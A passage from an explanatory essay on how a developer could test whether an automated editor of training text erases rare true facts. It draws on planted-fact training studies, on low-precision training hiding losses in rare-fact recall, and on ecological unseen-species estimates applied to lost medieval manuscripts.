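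A more basic limitation of small models is that they learn few rare facts from any text. For *LMEnt* (2025), Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues trained models with 170 million to 1 billion parameters on English Wikipedia. They tagged mentions of people, places and things, including indirect mentions such as "the team", to count how often any two appeared together. The models answered about 66% of quiz questions correctly when the subject and the answer often appeared together, but only 7.4% of all questions. If both successors fail on a fact, the comparison can't show that the editor removed it.

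A developer can avoid this problem by planting facts at known frequencies before the editing. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) planted passages in training data to study what models memorise. They trained pairs of models, with both models in a pair having either 1 billion or 8 billion parameters, on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. One model in each pair was trained on ordinary web text, and the other on the same text with added passages, including invented biographies. They chose at random how often each passage appeared, from never to 256 times. The additions made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus and did not measurably harm the models' general abilities.

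They also found that models memorise a passage less well when the same number of copies sits in a larger corpus, and that models can forget a passage they stop seeing. An editor that deletes a third of the corpus therefore makes every remaining fact relatively more frequent, which could hide some of the damage from editing. To control for this, the developer should train a third model on the original text, cut at random to the same length.

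### What the average loss misses

Developers usually track a training run by its *validation loss*, which measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't trained on. The loss is higher when the model gives lower probability to the correct next tokens. Developers might train the two successors, compare their losses and do no further testing if they match.

*What the Loss Curve Misses* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) shows why that isn't enough. The paper studies low-precision training, which saves computing power by rounding numbers heavily during calculations. Lu and Zhang trained identical small models with 16-bit numbers and with a simulated version of NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit format.

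The researchers trained models on invented biographies, each giving six facts about a person, such as birth city and employer. They divided the people into nine equal groups. People in the first group appeared once, those in the second twice, and so on, doubling up to 256 times in the ninth. Some models trained only on biographies. Others trained on a billion tokens, of which 7.2% came from biographies and the rest from educational web pages. The researchers then gave each model the start of a sentence about a person and checked whether it completed the fact. The main results come from six runs of each kind, with models of about 40 million parameters.

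| Effect of 4-bit training | Biographies only | Mixed with web text |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in validation loss | 0.5% | About 2% |
| Repetitions needed for equal recall | 1.32 times as many | 1.52 times as many |
| The same, comparing models at equal loss | 1.25 times as many | 1.22 times as many |

The 4-bit model needed about a third more exposures to a fact to learn it equally well, but its loss was only half a percent higher. A developer who saw that loss would probably conclude that the models had learned the same things.

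The average hides this because it counts common facts more often. Of every 511 biographies the model reads, 256 are about people in the most frequent group, and both models already know those facts. When Lu and Zhang weighted every fact equally, the 4-bit model's loss on the answers was 0.32 higher, meaning it gave the right words about 27% less probability on a typical fact. When they weighted facts by how often they appeared, the difference was 0.04, or about 4%. In the web-text version, the validation text contained none of the biographies, so it couldn't measure those facts.

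Some of the difference came from rounding while the models answered the questions. When both models answered using 16-bit calculations, the 4-bit model still needed 1.26 times as many repetitions on biographies alone and 1.30 times as many on the mixture. The result at equal loss is less certain, because in this check the uncertainty range for the mixture included the possibility of no difference.

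The study shows that average loss can miss damage to rare facts, but it can't show how much damage an editor does, because it is about rounding and every fact stayed in the training text. Editing the text could make such damage even harder to detect. Suppose one statement in 10,000 is a surprising truth and statements average 20 tokens. Suppose also that the successor's loss on one token of each surprising truth rises by 5, making the right word about 150 times less likely. The average loss would rise by only 0.000025, far too little to notice. If the developer had also edited the validation text, the average loss might even fall.

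### When no original survives

None of this helps if the original text is gone. Historians of medieval literature have the same problem, and Kestemont, Karsdorp and colleagues (2022), in *Forgotten Books*, borrowed a solution from ecology. Ecologists who survey a forest know that they have missed some species. If they saw many species only once and few of them twice, they have probably missed a lot. A method called Chao1 turns this into an estimate of the smallest likely number of unseen species:

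*f*<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup> / (2*f*<sub>2</sub>)

Here *f*<sub>1</sub> is the number of species seen once and *f*<sub>2</sub> the number seen twice. Kestemont and colleagues treated each heroic or chivalric story as a species and each surviving manuscript of it as a sighting. In six languages they counted 799 stories, of which 326 survive in one manuscript and 143 in two. The formula gives about 372 lost stories, so roughly 1,170 once existed and 68% survive. An extension of the method gives an estimate of about 40,600 manuscripts that once existed, of which the 3,648 known today are 9%.

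| Language | Stories surviving | Manuscripts surviving |
|---|---|---|
| Irish | 81% | 19% |
| German | 79% | 15% |
| Icelandic | 77% | 17% |
| French | 54% | 5% |
| Dutch | 49% | 8% |
| English | 39% | 5% |

The overall figure for manuscripts is close to the 7% that historians had estimated from medieval library catalogues. Because Chao1 gives a minimum for the losses, the true survival rates could be lower. Camps, Randon-Furling and Godreau (2025), in *On the Transmission of Texts*, simulated the copying and destruction of French manuscripts and estimated that 40% to 50% of the stories and about 1% of the manuscripts survive. In their simulations, Chao1 would have overstated the survival of stories by a factor of two. But their simulated copies were spread more evenly than the real ones, so the error in the real estimate may be smaller.

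The method counts a story as lost only if no copy is known. A manuscript of Acts in which Paul leaves Damascus by the gate, instead of being lowered in a basket, would still count as a sighting of Acts, and the totals would not reflect the change. Camps and colleagues estimate that the most recent common ancestor of a story's surviving copies was typically two copyings away from the author's original. Many stories therefore survive without their original wording.

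Ecologists' method of estimating unseen species from the number seen once or twice could fail to detect claims that an editor has erased. A developer using it would treat each claim as a species and each web page as a sighting. If an editor changes "doesn't dissolve" to "dissolves" on every page, the original claim vanishes and the usual one gains some sightings, but the number of claims seen once or twice could stay the same, leaving the estimate unchanged. The method might give a rough idea of how many whole documents have disappeared, if copies disappeared more or less by accident.

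### What the tests cost

At the Psellus specialist's pace of about six minutes per item, verifying 300 pairs of plants would take 60 hours, although checking an obscure measurement could take much longer than checking a Greek word. The computing needed for training varies widely. Lu and Zhang used a single consumer graphics card. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so even the smallest Hubble model took more than 2,000 times as much as one of Lu and Zhang's models trained on the web mixture. The largest Hubble model took about 40 times as much as the smallest.

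| Test | Main cost | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Planted pairs | Verifying a few hundred statements | Kinds of truth that nobody thought to plant |
| Later-confirmed claims | Expert time and a long wait | Truths that nobody has confirmed |
| Paired successors | Training several models | Facts too rare for a small model to learn from either text |
| Unseen-species estimate | Counting surviving copies | Altered wording and consistent deletion |

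The developer can easily repeat the test with planted pairs whenever it changes the editor or its instructions, using new plants each time in case the old ones have leaked into the editor's training text. The developer can also reuse the edited pages to train a pair of successors. If a plant appeared on 64 pages and the editor changed it on 50, questioning the successors would show whether the remaining 14 were enough for a successor to learn it.
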